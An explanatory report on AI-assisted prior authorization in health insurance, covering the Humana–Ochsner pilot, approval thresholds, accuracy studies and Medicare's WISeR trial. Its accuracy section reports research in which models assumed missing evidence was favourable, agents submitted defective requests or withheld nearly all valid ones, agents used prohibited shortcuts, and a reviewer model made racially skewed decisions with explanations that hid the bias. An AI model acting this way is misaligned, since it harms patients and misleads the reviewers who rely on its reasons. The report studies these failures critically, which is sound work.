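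HL7 allows a health record system to fill in the form by methods other than the insurer's programs, which leaves room for AI, provided that the result is overall at least as complete and accurate. A language model should easily be as complete, because the insurer's programs leave a blank wherever a fact is only in a note. Accuracy is harder to compare. A model that reads notes will sometimes misunderstand them. A program that copies a weight from a coded field will rarely copy it wrongly, but the recorded weight may itself be wrong.

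The table compares two versions of Mrs. Landry's chart. Her medical condition is the same in both. In the second version, a dermatologist outside Ochsner treated the rash, and Ochsner has only a scanned letter.

| Condition | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Fold reaches the pubic bone | Yes: surgeon's attestation | Yes: surgeon's attestation |
| Rash despite three months of treatment | Yes: visit notes from January and May | Unknown: letter mentions "creams" but gives no dates |
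| Weight stable for six months | Yes: five weights between 79 and 81 kg | Yes: the same weights |
| At least 18 months since surgery | Yes: surgery 24 months ago | Yes: the same date |

In the first version, all four answers are yes. The software completes the form, someone in the surgeon's office confirms it, and Humana's system can approve the operation within seconds.

In the second version, the result is unknown, so the software stops and asks the surgeon's office when the dermatologist started treatment and how long it lasted. With a manual request, the office might have sent it without noticing the gap, and the insurer might have asked about it days later. Now staff can call the dermatologist the same afternoon. If a fuller letter arrives, the software checks the chart again and sends the request. If nobody can find the dates, the request goes to a human reviewer at Humana with the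 gap marked.

Most of the request is a form, but some insurers also want a letter explaining why the patient needs the service. A language model can write the letter in seconds, but it may slightly exaggerate what is in the chart, for instance by turning "has tried creams" into "months of failed treatment". One safeguard is to allow only sentences that the software can trace to a passage in the chart.

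### Rules, classifiers and language models

"AI" can refer to quite different kinds of software, and some steps need none of them. A fixed rule, such as "surgery date at least 18 months before today", gives the same output for the same input, and anyone can inspect it. Rules suit code lookups, date arithmetic, and combining the answers in the tree, but they can't read prose. According to Humana's *Medicare Advantage and Dual Eligible Special Needs Plans Prior Authorization and Notification* (2026), providers can make sure that Humana pays a certain kind of claim correctly by adding a billing modifier or sending medical records that show the member is in an active course of treatment. A rule can check for the modifier, but it can't read the records.

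A statistical classifier learns from past examples and gives a probability. It suits sorting tasks, such as telling a therapy note from a consent form or predicting which requests will need a specialist reviewer. It's a poor way to decide whether a patient meets the criteria. A classifier trained on an insurer's past decisions predicts what the insurer's reviewers would have decided, including their mistakes, and it normally can't identify which criterion the patient didn't meet.

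Language models are suited to the reading and writing tasks, which are finding evidence in notes, drafting the tree, and requesting missing facts from staff. In Mrs. Landry's case, a language model would find her treatment dates, one rule would calculate the number of months between them, and another would combine the four answers.

A current language model could probably decide a request in one step from the chart and the policy. Splitting the work into steps lets people find the model's mistakes. If the model misreads a date, the wrong date appears next to the passage it came from, and a nurse can see what happened. A single verdict is harder to check, even with a written explanation, because the explanation may not reflect how the model reached it.

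### When to approve without a person

The usual rule is to approve a request automatically if the software's confidence that the evidence meets each required condition is above a set level, and to send it to a person otherwise. The software never denies a request. Even one that clearly appears to fail a condition goes to a person, because the software may have misread the chart or the patient may deserve an exception.

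The rule depends on a confidence score, which might come from the language model's own estimate, from agreement among several separate readings, or from a second model that checks the first. A score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 95% of answers scored 0.95 are correct. Developers can test calibration on charts that clinicians have already reviewed. They need to repeat the test for different kinds of services, since a model that reads lab reports well may do worse with therapy notes.

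Small doubts also add up. If the software is 95% sure of each of Mrs. Landry's four conditions, and its errors are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81%. So an insurer that wants to be 95% sure of the whole request needs almost 99% for each condition. (Errors often aren't independent, for instance when two answers come from the same misfiled note, and then the true figure differs.)

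The next table uses invented numbers to show how the threshold affects the outcome when each request gets a single score. Of the 1,000 requests, 900 meet the criteria.

| Threshold | Touchless approvals | Approved by mistake | Sent to a person | Of these, requests that meet the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 2 | 600 | 502 |
| 0.95 | 600 | 9 | 400 | 309 |
| 0.80 | 800 | 40 | 200 | 140 |
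| None (approve everything) | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 adds 200 touchless approvals and 7 mistakes. Lowering it again to 0.80 adds another 200 approvals and 31 more mistakes. A touchless approval rate therefore means little without an error rate, because any developer can raise the approval rate by accepting more mistakes, without improving the AI.

The best threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a human review costs the insurer $50 and is always correct. If a mistaken approval costs $10,000, reviewing a request is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.5% ($50 ÷ $10,000), so the threshold should be 0.995. For a $500 scan, the same calculation gives 0.90. One threshold for all services would therefore be too strict for cheap scans or too loose for expensive operations. The calculation also leaves out harm to patients. Including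 the harm of delaying an operation someone needs lowers the threshold, and including the risk of surgery someone didn't need raises it.

No threshold would get the second version of Mrs. Landry's request approved automatically, unless the insurer stopped requiring evidence for that condition. The dates are missing from the dermatologist's letter, however well the software reads it. The number of requests approved without human review therefore depends on the quality of the charts as well as on the AI, and a better model won't help when the facts were never recorded.

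### AI for the provider, the insurer, or both

Providers can use AI to prepare the request. The AI can search the whole chart, and the people using it want the approval. If it makes a mistake, the insurer receives a wrong or incomplete request but can still notice the problem. Insurers can use AI to decide the request or to advise the person who does. This AI usually has access only to what the provider sent and the insurer's own records of past claims. Its mistakes stand unless a reviewer catches them or someone appeals.

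When the provider and the insurer each have their own system, the two systems do much of the same work. The provider's AI finds the sentence about the rash and sends the note, and then a nurse or another AI at the insurer reads the same note. This repetition is wasteful, but the second reading is also an independent check.

If the insurer and the provider share one workflow, they can skip the second reading of the chart. The insurer puts its criteria into the provider's health record, the AI checks the chart against them, and the insurer accepts the result. The provider's staff learn what is missing before they send the request, so the insurer gets a complete one the first time. But if the AI misreads the note, there is no second reader to catch the error. The insurer could partly make up for this by having nurses recheck a random sample of approved requests, and it could use the error rate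 they find to set the threshold.

Pennic (2026), in *Blue Cross MA and Tufts Medicine Partner with Humata Health and NEHEN*, reports that a Massachusetts insurer and a health system have formed a partnership similar to Humana and Ochsner's, with Humata Health supplying the automation. A shared supplier has to satisfy two customers who want different thresholds for automatic approval. The health system would like more requests approved without human review, but the insurer has reason to want a stricter threshold because it pays for most of the mistakes.

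Sharing a workflow also affects how much of the chart the insurer can see. With a standard DTR form, the insurer sees the answers only when the provider submits them. With a question-by-question form, it receives each answer as it comes in, including answers for requests that the provider later decides not to send, though HL7 notes limits on how the insurer can use them. HL7 requires health record systems to keep the insurer's access as narrow as feasible for CRD, and to let providers review and withhold clinical data before a PAS request goes out. Providers can turn that review off, and a system built for touchless approvals would probably have it off, because such a system is meant to remove that kind of work.

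The pilot's AI could be preparing requests for Ochsner, applying Humana's criteria on Humana's behalf, or both.

### Practical obstacles

Unstructured notes are the main reason to use AI, but they also limit what it can do. Outside records may never arrive, faxes may be illegible, and two notes may contradict each other. Health systems could avoid some of these problems by having clinicians enter more facts, such as the start date of each treatment, as coded data that even standard DTR programs could find. But that would move work from office staff to clinicians, who already complain about how much they have to type. HL7 also asks insurers to write questions that data already in the chart can answer.

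Criteria and requirements also change. Humana's Virginia list took effect on July 1, 2026, and Humana revised it on October 5. DTR handles this fairly well because the health record downloads the form again for each new order, and forms can carry an expiry date. If a form expires before staff finish it, they have to start again with the new version. HL7 also forbids the software from copying answers from an old form into a new one, because the clinical information may be out of date.

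The AI needs more upkeep. When an insurer changes a criterion, someone has to update the decision tree and retest the software, because a model that was good at finding three months of treatment may be worse at finding "an adequate trial" of it. The insurer also has to keep the old versions so it can explain past decisions when patients appeal.

Before a health record system can use an insurer's CRD server, people on both sides have to exchange security credentials, confirm that the server acts for that insurer, and decide which patient data it may access. A hospital has to repeat this for each insurer unless both belong to a shared network. One central service connects Humana to all of athenahealth's participating practices, which avoids much of the repetition. Ochsner's instant checks in Epic started with only three insurers, though the federal deadline in January 2027 should bring in more.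 Until an insurer is connected, AI can still prepare the request, but a person or other software has to enter it in a web portal or fax it.

Connecting to an insurer may not be enough, because insurers hand some reviews to other companies. On its Illinois list for dual plans, Humana (2026) assigns prior authorization in the category that includes tumour ablation to the firm Evolent. HL7 wants providers to need only one address for each type of coverage, with the insurer passing requests on. A provider gets a fast answer only if the outside firm's systems are also fast.

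PAS excludes drugs under a pharmacy benefit, which have their own electronic system. It also lacks some of X12's special fields for home oxygen, home health care and ambulance transport. The missing fields matter for an insurer like Humana because its older members use these services a lot.

Finally, the insurer may approve something slightly different from what the surgeon does. Clinicians order care in clinical terms, and staff usually assign the billing codes later, so a CRD server often has to guess the codes and make its answer conditional on them. Suppose Mrs. Landry's surgeon gets approval for code 15830 and then decides to tighten her abdominal wall during the same operation. That adds code 15847, which is also on Humana's Virginia list. If nobody updates the request, Humana could refuse to pay for the extra work, even though the AI read every note correctly.

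## How accurately does AI match patient records to coverage criteria?

Accuracy figures for the pilot don't seem to be public, so the best guide is the limited research on similar software. The closest published test covers 83 requests, and most of the other studies use invented patients. An ideal study would run the software on patients' full charts for thousands of real requests, compare its answers with those of independent reviewers, and report separate results for requests that meet the criteria and requests that don't.

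### Duke's test on past requests

Duke Health, a health system in North Carolina, built an assistant that reads a patient's chart and checks it against an insurer's criteria for a drug. If the patient meets them, it drafts a cover letter and lists the records to send. If not, it tells staff to stop and shows which criteria the patient fails.

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation tested the assistant on past cases for three drugs: Ocrevus (for multiple sclerosis), Botox (for migraine), and Pluvicto (for prostate cancer). The team prepared the reference answers from the case files, which included approvals and denials. The language model, which the institute doesn't name, got the authorization status right in all 83 cases and made 7 errors across 970 criteria. *Implementation and Evaluation of an AI-Based Prior Authorization Assistant* (Dutta, 2026) reports 30 Ocrevus cases with 12 criteria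 each and 31 Botox cases with 14 each. That leaves 22 Pluvicto cases with an average of 8.

These results probably overstate the assistant's accuracy. When an answer didn't match the reference, the team reviewed the case, changed the prompt or added source data, and tested the same case again, so the developers tuned the assistant on the cases they scored it on. Even if all 83 cases had been new, a perfect score would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3.5%. The institute also gives no separate scores for approvals and denials. The three drugs tested have short, fixed checklists, which makes them easier to assess than the range of surgery, imaging and inpatient care that Humana reviews.

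### When a fact is missing

Seo, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, do separate the outcomes. They gave six models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI South Korea's rules on paying for cancer drugs, along with 222 invented patients. For each of 74 treatments, one patient met every condition, one clearly failed a condition, and one had a record missing a fact needed to decide. Three specialists in gynaecological cancer and a nurse who reviews insurance cases checked the reference answers.

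The models correctly classified 93.2% to 98.6% of the eligible patients and 86.5% to 97.3% of the ineligible ones, but they recognised only 44.6% to 70.3% of the cases where the record was too incomplete to decide. When they got these cases wrong, they nearly always called the patient eligible. GPT-5.4 called 37 of the 74 undecidable patients eligible and 4 ineligible, and even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, called 21 eligible. The models did worst on uterine cancer, where a treatment can have up to 11 conditions, recognising only 16.7% of the incomplete records. Prompting them to check each condition step by step made no significant difference.

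The design in Mrs. Landry's example depends on the software answering "unknown" when the dermatologist's letter gives no dates, which is the answer these models were worst at giving. Approving her operation might still be right, since she may well have used the cream for three months, but the insurer would be paying without the evidence it asked for.

Seo and colleagues gave the models neat lists of facts, so the models never had to search a chart. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) tested chart search too, but with clinical questions instead of coverage decisions. The study ran 16 AI agents (language models that use other software to carry out tasks in steps) on 750 cases from real hospital records. Each agent had to search the patient's chart, often apply a written medical standard, and answer yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". Three AI systems set the reference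 answers, which matched clinicians' independent judgment in 91% of a sample.

The best agent was right in 76.1% of cases. Agents gave a firm answer in 21% to 55% of the cases where the record didn't support one. Declining to answer when the record was clear was much less common, at 7% to 17%. In one case, 13 of the 16 agents gave a firm answer about a patient with liver disease who had become confused, even though nobody had tested the fluid in the patient's abdomen for infection, the most dangerous possible trigger of the confusion.

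The agents mostly repeated their wrong answers when Chatrath and colleagues ran them again. An insurer that measures confidence by having a model read the chart several times would miss many of these mistakes, because the readings would agree. The agents also reached some correct answers through shortcuts that the clinicians had prohibited, and scores fell by 5 to 15 points when the researchers stopped counting those answers.

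### When the software also sends the request

Reading a chart correctly doesn't guarantee that an agent will act on what it found. In *Hard to Halt*, Nie, Chung and colleagues (2026) built a simulated insurer portal for genetic sequencing requests and 836 invented patient records, some with defects that should have stopped the request. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 completed more than 93% of the tasks but almost never held back a defective request. When the researchers instead showed Gemini 3 Pro the defective records and asked about them directly, it identified 91% of the problems.

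*AutoOnboarder* (Arora and Liu, 2026), a follow-up with harder cases, found the reverse. It tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on 141 defective and 39 valid requests. The model stopped 64% of the defective requests for the right reason but also withheld 38 of the 39 valid ones. The researchers suspect that the supplier had changed the model's behaviour, but they also used a different version of the model and more kinds of defect, so the cause is unclear.

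A second AI then adjusted the agent's instructions, model and surrounding software, using 20 practice cases. Three attempts from the same starting point produced agents that submitted 18, 37 and 2 of the 39 valid requests. An accuracy figure therefore applies to a whole setup, and changing any part of it can make the figure obsolete.

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) simulated provider and insurer work, with 25 tasks for each. The best agent completed 29.3% of the provider tasks, and another completed 41.3% of the insurer reviews. An agent failed if it got the decision right but skipped a required step or wrote a poor review note, so these rates don't measure decision accuracy alone. In a separate trial, one agent prepared 23 requests and another reviewed them. None passed every check on both sides.

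The researchers also sorted 5,886 failures by cause, including failures in a third type of task, managing patients' care. Poor medical or procedural judgment accounted for 35%, unfinished work for 23%, misread policies for 13%, and invented facts for less than 1%.

The pilot could do much better than any of these agents. It may use newer models, and its developers can build fixed steps around them instead of leaving the whole job to one agent. But they would have to show that it does better on Ochsner's own requests.

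### The recurring errors

AI can miss facts that are in a patient's record. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested 16 models on 1,664 questions about the real records of 183 patients who had breast cancer screening or treatment. The larger models answered up to about 95% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% for one small model and 45% for a simple text search. In prior authorization, a missed fact usually means that a patient who qualifies waits while staff look for evidence already in the chart.

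Models rarely seem to invent a treatment outright. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) found no invented clinical facts in letters that three models wrote for 45 fictional scenarios, though the letters often lacked administrative details that insurers need. In *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology* (Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT-5's letters for 29 kidney-medicine scenarios were also clinically coherent, but their billing codes and references were less reliable.

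Models much more often treat a missing fact as favourable. Of the 235 errors that Seo and colleagues classified, 196 came from filling a gap in the record. They point out that when a chart has no record of earlier treatment, a clinician may reasonably conclude that the patient had none, whereas an insurance reviewer has to treat it as missing evidence. Models trained on medical writing may have learned to read charts the way clinicians do, though the study didn't test that explanation.

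**Outdated notes.** A model can misjudge a request by relying on an outdated note. For example, it might use a January note that a patient's rash has cleared and miss a May note that it came back. There is little evidence on how often models make this mistake. Arora and Liu included 18 requests for patients who had already had the requested sequencing or had received a diagnosis from an earlier test, but their main scores combine these with requests that had other defects.

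Software can also read the chart correctly but apply the wrong part of the policy. *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (2026) gives the example of starting a patient on an insulin pump. A search for similar text finds passages about diabetes education, but the rule that decides coverage is probably a short paragraph under medical equipment. In the Korean test, most models missed a footnote that restricts certain drugs to designated hospitals.

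Good results with one insurer's rules may not carry over to another's. *Major insurers share prior authorization requirements for just 14% of services*, from Becker's Payer Issues, describes a comparison of Aetna, Humana and UnitedHealthcare. Only 14% of the procedure codes that needed approval from at least one of the three needed it from all of them. Ochsner would therefore need to run new tests before using the pilot's software for other insurers.

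Some apparent errors are disagreements about what a rule means. The specialists in the Korean study noticed that the national insurer pays for some treatments that don't strictly meet its written guideline. Seo and colleagues followed the guideline, so they would have marked a model wrong for saying that one of these treatments was covered.

In *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, act as an insurer's reviewer 19,900 times. Every invented patient had the same tongue cancer, and the model had to approve either a tissue flap from the forearm or a cheaper skin graft. It approved the flap for 73% of 30-year-old Asian men but only 30% of 30-year-old Black men. Its written reasons never mentioned race or sex, so a nurse who read them would not have noticed the difference.

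This pattern changed when the prompt also gave the patient's socioeconomic status. The model then chose the flap for 57% of well-off Black patients and 24% of well-off white patients. Irrelevant details clearly swayed the model, but the results don't show a consistent preference by race.

The researchers had made the case ambiguous on purpose. When they added details of the tumour and a statement that the flap should work better, the model chose the flap for at least 98% of patients in every racial and socioeconomic group. It still chose the flap for only 77% of heavy drinkers and 60% of people who used illegal drugs. Some of that gap could reflect real surgical risk, but the model's explanations for refusing drug users the flap often cited doubts that they would follow instructions after the operation. If missing details leave more room for bias, the patients most exposed are probably those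 with the least complete records, such as people who get care at several unconnected clinics.

### How often human reviewers agree

People also make mistakes, and two careful reviewers sometimes reach different answers. Researchers often measure reviewers' agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

In the Korean study, the insurance nurse agreed with the specialists on 211 of the 222 cases, or 95%, with a kappa of 0.93. Those cases were short lists of facts, and experts agreed less when they had to find the answers in long records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) sorted the questions into three levels and reported agreement of 83% at the first, 75% at the second and 61% at the third, with kappas from 0.69 down to 0.57.

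Those percentages make the experts look worse than they were. In about three-quarters of the disagreements that the study resolved, the two answers were interchangeable or the difference had no clinical importance. Only 8% were clinically significant. A difference with no clinical importance could still affect a coverage decision, though. Doctors might not care whether a patient used a cream for ten weeks or twelve, but the answer would decide coverage under a three-month rule.

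None of this measures how often two of Humana's reviewers would agree on the same real request. Without that figure, it's hard to judge any score for the pilot. If two nurses agree on 90% of requests, software that agrees with one of them 90% of the time does about as well as a second nurse.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests, of which 9,200 meet the criteria, and its software approves 95% of those (8,740) and 10% of the other 800 (80). The software approves 8,820 requests in total, 80 of them wrongly, and leaves 1,180 unapproved, of which 460 meet the criteria.

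If leaving a request unapproved counts as a "no", the software is right about 9,460 requests, or 94.6%, compared with 92% for approving everything unread. The 94.6% doesn't show what happens to the 1,180 patients whose requests the software leaves unapproved. The table compares two possibilities for them, assuming that human reviewers are always right.

| | People review the 1,180 | The insurer denies the 1,180 automatically |
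|---|---|---|
| Approved in total | 9,280 | 8,820 |
| Approved wrongly | 80 | 80 |
| Denied in total | 720 | 1,180 |
| Denied wrongly | 0 | 460 |
| Requests that a person reads | 1,180 | 0 |

With human review, the insurer's staff read 12% of the requests, and the 460 patients who qualified but whom the software didn't approve only had to wait longer for a decision. If the reviewers were wrong in 5% of cases, they would deny 23 patients who qualify and approve 36 who don't.

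With automatic denial, 39% of denials are wrong, and one in 20 patients who qualify is denied. If patients appealed at the 2024 Medicare Advantage rate of 11.5%, about 407 of the 460 wrongly denied patients would still have no approval, even if every appeal succeeded.

Another system could have the same overall accuracy but make a different mix of mistakes. If it approved all 9,200 good requests and wrongly approved 540 of the other 800, it would also be right 94.6% of the time. It would never refuse a patient who qualifies, but it would make almost seven times as many mistaken approvals.

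The 10% figure may also be too optimistic if many of the 800 requests are incomplete. The models in the Korean study labeled 28% to 50% of patients whose eligibility couldn't be determined as eligible. At those rates, the software would approve roughly 230 to 400 of the 800 requests without the required evidence, but its overall accuracy would only fall to between 91% and 93%.

### What a test of the pilot should measure

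A sound test would start from physicians' orders, because software like Duke's can prompt staff to stop before they send a request. If the staff then give up, the insurer has no request to deny and records no denial, even if the software missed a fact in the chart. The test should use cases the developers didn't see while building the system, including patients with incomplete records.

The most important part is a blind second review. Humana and Ochsner would draw a random sample of automatic approvals and another of cases the software sent to people, mix them, and hide the software's answer and the original decision from reviewers. Two reviewers would judge each case separately, and a third would settle disagreements. The sampled approvals would reveal mistakes like the 80 in the example. The cases sent to people would reveal delays like the 460, and could also reveal wrong denials by staff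 who had deferred to the software. The reviewers would need the full chart, because the passages the software selected can't show what it overlooked.

The sample of approvals has to be fairly large, because mistakes among them should be rare. In the example, about 0.9% of approvals were wrong. A sample of 300 would contain around three mistakes, which is compatible with a true error rate of 0.2% to 2.9%. With 1,000 approvals and nine mistakes, the range narrows to 0.4% to 1.7%.

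The partners should publish the results by type of service, and separately for requests that meet the criteria, requests that fail them, and requests that can't be decided without more evidence. For each mistake, the reviewers could record whether the software missed a fact, assumed one, relied on an old note or misread the policy, so the developers know what to fix.

Even 1,000 cases may include too few patients from smaller groups to compare error rates. The developers could also run the same chart several times, changing only the patient's race, age or postcode, as Wu and colleagues did with invented patients. Any change in the answer would need a medical explanation.

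Finally, the same reviewers should judge a sample of requests that people prepared and decided during the same months. That would show whether the software makes more mistakes than the process it replaces. Humana and Ochsner would need to repeat at least a smaller version of the test whenever they change the model, the prompts or the coverage criteria.

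## What have other automated programmes achieved?

Of the programmes that resemble the pilot, only one, a trial in traditional Medicare, has results with an outside comparison group. Those results measure how much care patients received, not whether the decisions were right. Most of the other figures come from companies that sell the software. The Medicare trial is the most useful case because journalists and a lawsuit have made much of it public, and because one of its contractors, Cohere Health, also works for Humana.

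### How Medicare's trial works

CMS started the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) on January 1, 2026, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and plans to run it for six years. It covers 13 services, including steroid injections into the spine for back pain, kyphoplasty (an operation on fractured vertebrae), implanted nerve stimulators, and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. In some states the list also includes skin substitutes for chronic wounds. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) puts the number at 41, presumably because it counts individual procedures within the 13 groups.

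According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency looked for services that already had public coverage criteria and that could harm patients who didn't need them. Some also had a history of fraud. CMS left out emergency care, inpatient-only care, and services that would put patients at substantial risk if delayed.

Traditional Medicare had required no advance approval for most of these services. Doctors in the six states can still treat first and send the claim afterwards, but the contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays, and the doctor may get nothing. According to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, doctors who want an answer in advance can send the request to the contractor or to the regional company that processes Medicare claims, which forwards it to the contractor. The contractor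 should answer within three days. Doctors can resubmit a rejected request as often as they like.

A private technology company reviews the requests in each state. CMS encourages these contractors to use AI and wants them to approve requests automatically where possible, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial.

CMS pays the contractors a share of the spending they avert, whereas it pays the regional claims companies for the cost of their reviews. A contractor therefore earns more when Medicare pays for less care. In 2025 a CMS spokesperson told KFF Health News that contractors' pay could not be "tied to denial rates" (*AI Will Soon Have a Say in Approving or Denying Medicare Treatments*). The formula may not include denial rates, but more denials still tend to mean more averted spending.

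CMS has several safeguards against unjustified denials. It audits decisions and takes back the contractor's payment for any denial overturned on appeal. The contractor also bears the cost of handling resubmissions and gets paid only once per patient. Poor quality scores reduce its pay by only 5% to 10%, according to records that the digital rights group EFF obtained by suing CMS.

The quality penalty is weak by itself. Suppose a contractor would earn $100,000 for the spending it averts. If it averted 20% more through unjustified denials, and CMS cut its pay by the full 10%, it would still earn $108,000 ($120,000 × 0.9). The denials would leave it worse off only if enough providers appealed or resubmitted, or if CMS withheld its payments or ended its contract.

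### Errors and delays in the first months

Tahir interviewed patients, doctors and contractors for a KFF Health News story, which Local News Matters republished. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer, had driven to Oklahoma City every quarter for years to get a spinal injection. In February he learned on arrival that he now needed approval, and having to return meant he spent 10 hours on the road for one injection. A New Jersey doctor said one of her patients had gone to hospital for more expensive care by the time the approval arrived.

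Other complaints concerned the reviews themselves. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, documented four times that a patient had no numbness, and the reviewer still rejected the patient's operation because of numbness. An Arizona doctor requested a neck injection for a patient and received a denial about the middle of the back. A supervisor at another Oklahoma practice said reviewers asked for images that were already in the file.

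Doctors suspect that AI caused some of these errors. Webb's case looks like a language model misreading a negative, but a hurried person could make the same mistake, and Tahir's account doesn't show which it was. Jeremy Friese, chief executive of Humata Health, the Oklahoma contractor, said he hadn't heard of any AI hallucinations. If the contractors followed the rule on human review, a clinician reviewed and approved each of these denials.

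Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre running the trial, replied that it aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care. He said contractors were resolving a backlog of payments and CMS would use providers' feedback to help them understand the process. He also acknowledged that only a small percentage of providers commit waste, fraud or abuse.

CMS had been harsher in private. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters from the agency confronting four of the six contractors between January and March. Genzeon took full responsibility for its backlog and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start, and said its clinical reviews were unaffected. Hanson points out that the letters don't establish that any patient lost necessary care.

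Cohere and Humata are not among the four. Both had already automated prior authorization elsewhere, which may have helped, although CMS wanted all six companies to have such experience. The table's Texas figures come from PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, and its other figures come from Hanson, EFF and Tahir.

| State | Contractor | Reported for the first half of 2026 |
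|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter | CMS learned in February that it had sent no decision letters |
| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter on February 6, some for 23 days |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | Online portal due January 5, still not working on February 5 |
| Oklahoma | Humata Health | "Immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data support approval |
| Texas | Cohere Health | 62% approved on first submission, 84% after physician review |
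| Washington | Virtix Health | More denials than approvals in the first three months |

If the two Texas percentages describe the same requests, then 38 of every 100 did not pass at first, and physicians approved 22 of those. The remaining 16% were rejected, compared with 22.9% of the hospital outpatient requests that Medicare's ordinary reviewers handled in fiscal 2024. The comparison is loose because the services differ, but it suggests that a contractor paid a share of the savings won't necessarily have an extreme denial rate.

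Washington has the most data on waiting times. Hanson reports that in an April survey of 16 hospitals there, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that had once been completed in about two. Sen. Cantwell's office published figures from the University of Washington's medical system, where answers took 15 to 20 days and almost 100 patients were waiting for spinal injections. The office says approval used to take one day for urgent requests and three days for standard ones, but it isn't clear what those figures measured, since traditional Medicare mostly didn't require approval for these services before. The hospitals and the senator oppose the trial, and Washington's contractor was one of the most troubled, so the other states may have done better.

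The Ohio records suggest that some of the delay was unrelated to medical judgement. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. In March, an Ohio provider complained of waiting more than a month and a half for the tracking number needed for a claim. The records that EFF describes don't show whether Innovaccer was still approving every request by then, but a contractor that does so can still delay care if it doesn't deliver its decisions.

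Since then CMS has started to exempt some providers. APMA's *CMS WISeR Model Introduces Gold Carding Exemptions in Texas* (2026) reports that Cohere's exemptions, called gold cards, took effect on July 7 and last a year. Congress could still end WISeR. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal, but a House committee had already approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for the programme. That bill stalled, and the temporary funding law that keeps WISeR running expires on December 11, 2026.

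### What happened to patients' use of care

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first study of WISeR's effects in *JAMA* in October 2026, with funding from Arnold Ventures. They used Epic Cosmos, a large database of electronic health records, to compare the six states with the rest of the country in the two years before the launch and the six months after. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that, relative to the trend elsewhere, spinal injections fell by 15% and the other services by about 20%.

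*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reproduces the unadjusted changes in use. Injections fell by 7% in the six states but rose by 14% elsewhere, so much of the effect was to prevent growth. Use of the other services fell by 22% in the six states and by 4% elsewhere.

As a check, Neprash and Barnett looked at services that CMS had planned to include but never did. Use of these fell by 2% in the six states and rose by 5% elsewhere, but the difference was not statistically significant. This supports their conclusion that the approval requirement caused the drop in the services it covered, though the check is fairly weak. According to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, two services that CMS delayed account for under 1% of spending on the whole list. If those are the services in the check, there may be too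 few procedures to rule out another cause for several points of the drop.

The effect also shrank between the first and second quarters, from about 21% to 9% for injections and from 21% to 18% for the other services. Doctors may have learned what to write in a request, or the contractors may have fixed their portals. Part of the early drop may also have been a delay, with some patients getting in May the injection they couldn't get in February. Barnett thinks doctors may be adapting quickly, and asks whether the extra work is justified if it changes little about who gets care.

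Neprash and Barnett can't tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Their comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because it sets AI-supported review against no review. Medicare's earlier ambulance scheme also reduced spending, without depending on AI. Separate results for Ohio would help, because if use fell just as much there while Innovaccer was approving everything, the paperwork alone was enough to put doctors off.

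### Automation between insurers and providers

The Humana pilot has more in common with programmes that automate requests insurers already require. Optum, a UnitedHealth Group company, launched two such tools in early 2026. The Becker's article *Optum rolls out AI-powered prior authorization tools for payers, providers* describes Digital Auth Complete, which Optum built with Humata. It works inside a provider's electronic health record, where it determines whether a request is necessary, gathers the documents and submits them. The second tool, InterQual Auth Accelerator, picks out the relevant clinical facts for an insurer's reviewer.

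John Kontor, a senior vice president at Optum Insight, told Becker's, "We do not and will not automate denials." Most insurers that use the accelerator have not automated approvals either. They started by having the AI organise the evidence and a person make every decision.

Pennic (2026), in *Optum Launches AI Platform to Erase Prior Auth Friction*, reports that the insurer's tool cut review time by 56%. The provider's tool reduced manual steps by 45%, increased "processing efficiency" by 80%, and got 96% of requests approved the first time. These are Optum's early results, and Pennic describes no comparison group.

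The figures are also less dramatic than they sound. If 80% more efficiency means that staff handle 1.8 times as many requests in the same time, each request takes about 44% less time. This is close to the 45% cut in manual steps, so the two figures may describe the same gain. The 96% approval rate is not far above the usual rate in Medicare Advantage, and without the same providers' approval rate before they had the tool, it is impossible to tell how much the tool raised approvals.

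Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts and Tufts Medicine announced their project with Humata in October 2026. The software will check a patient's records against the insurer's criteria when the doctor places the order, and a regional data network will carry the messages in FHIR format. The partners are starting with outpatient imaging such as MRI scans and plan to add other services. Pennic reports that they aim to get answers in minutes instead of days, but they have no results yet.

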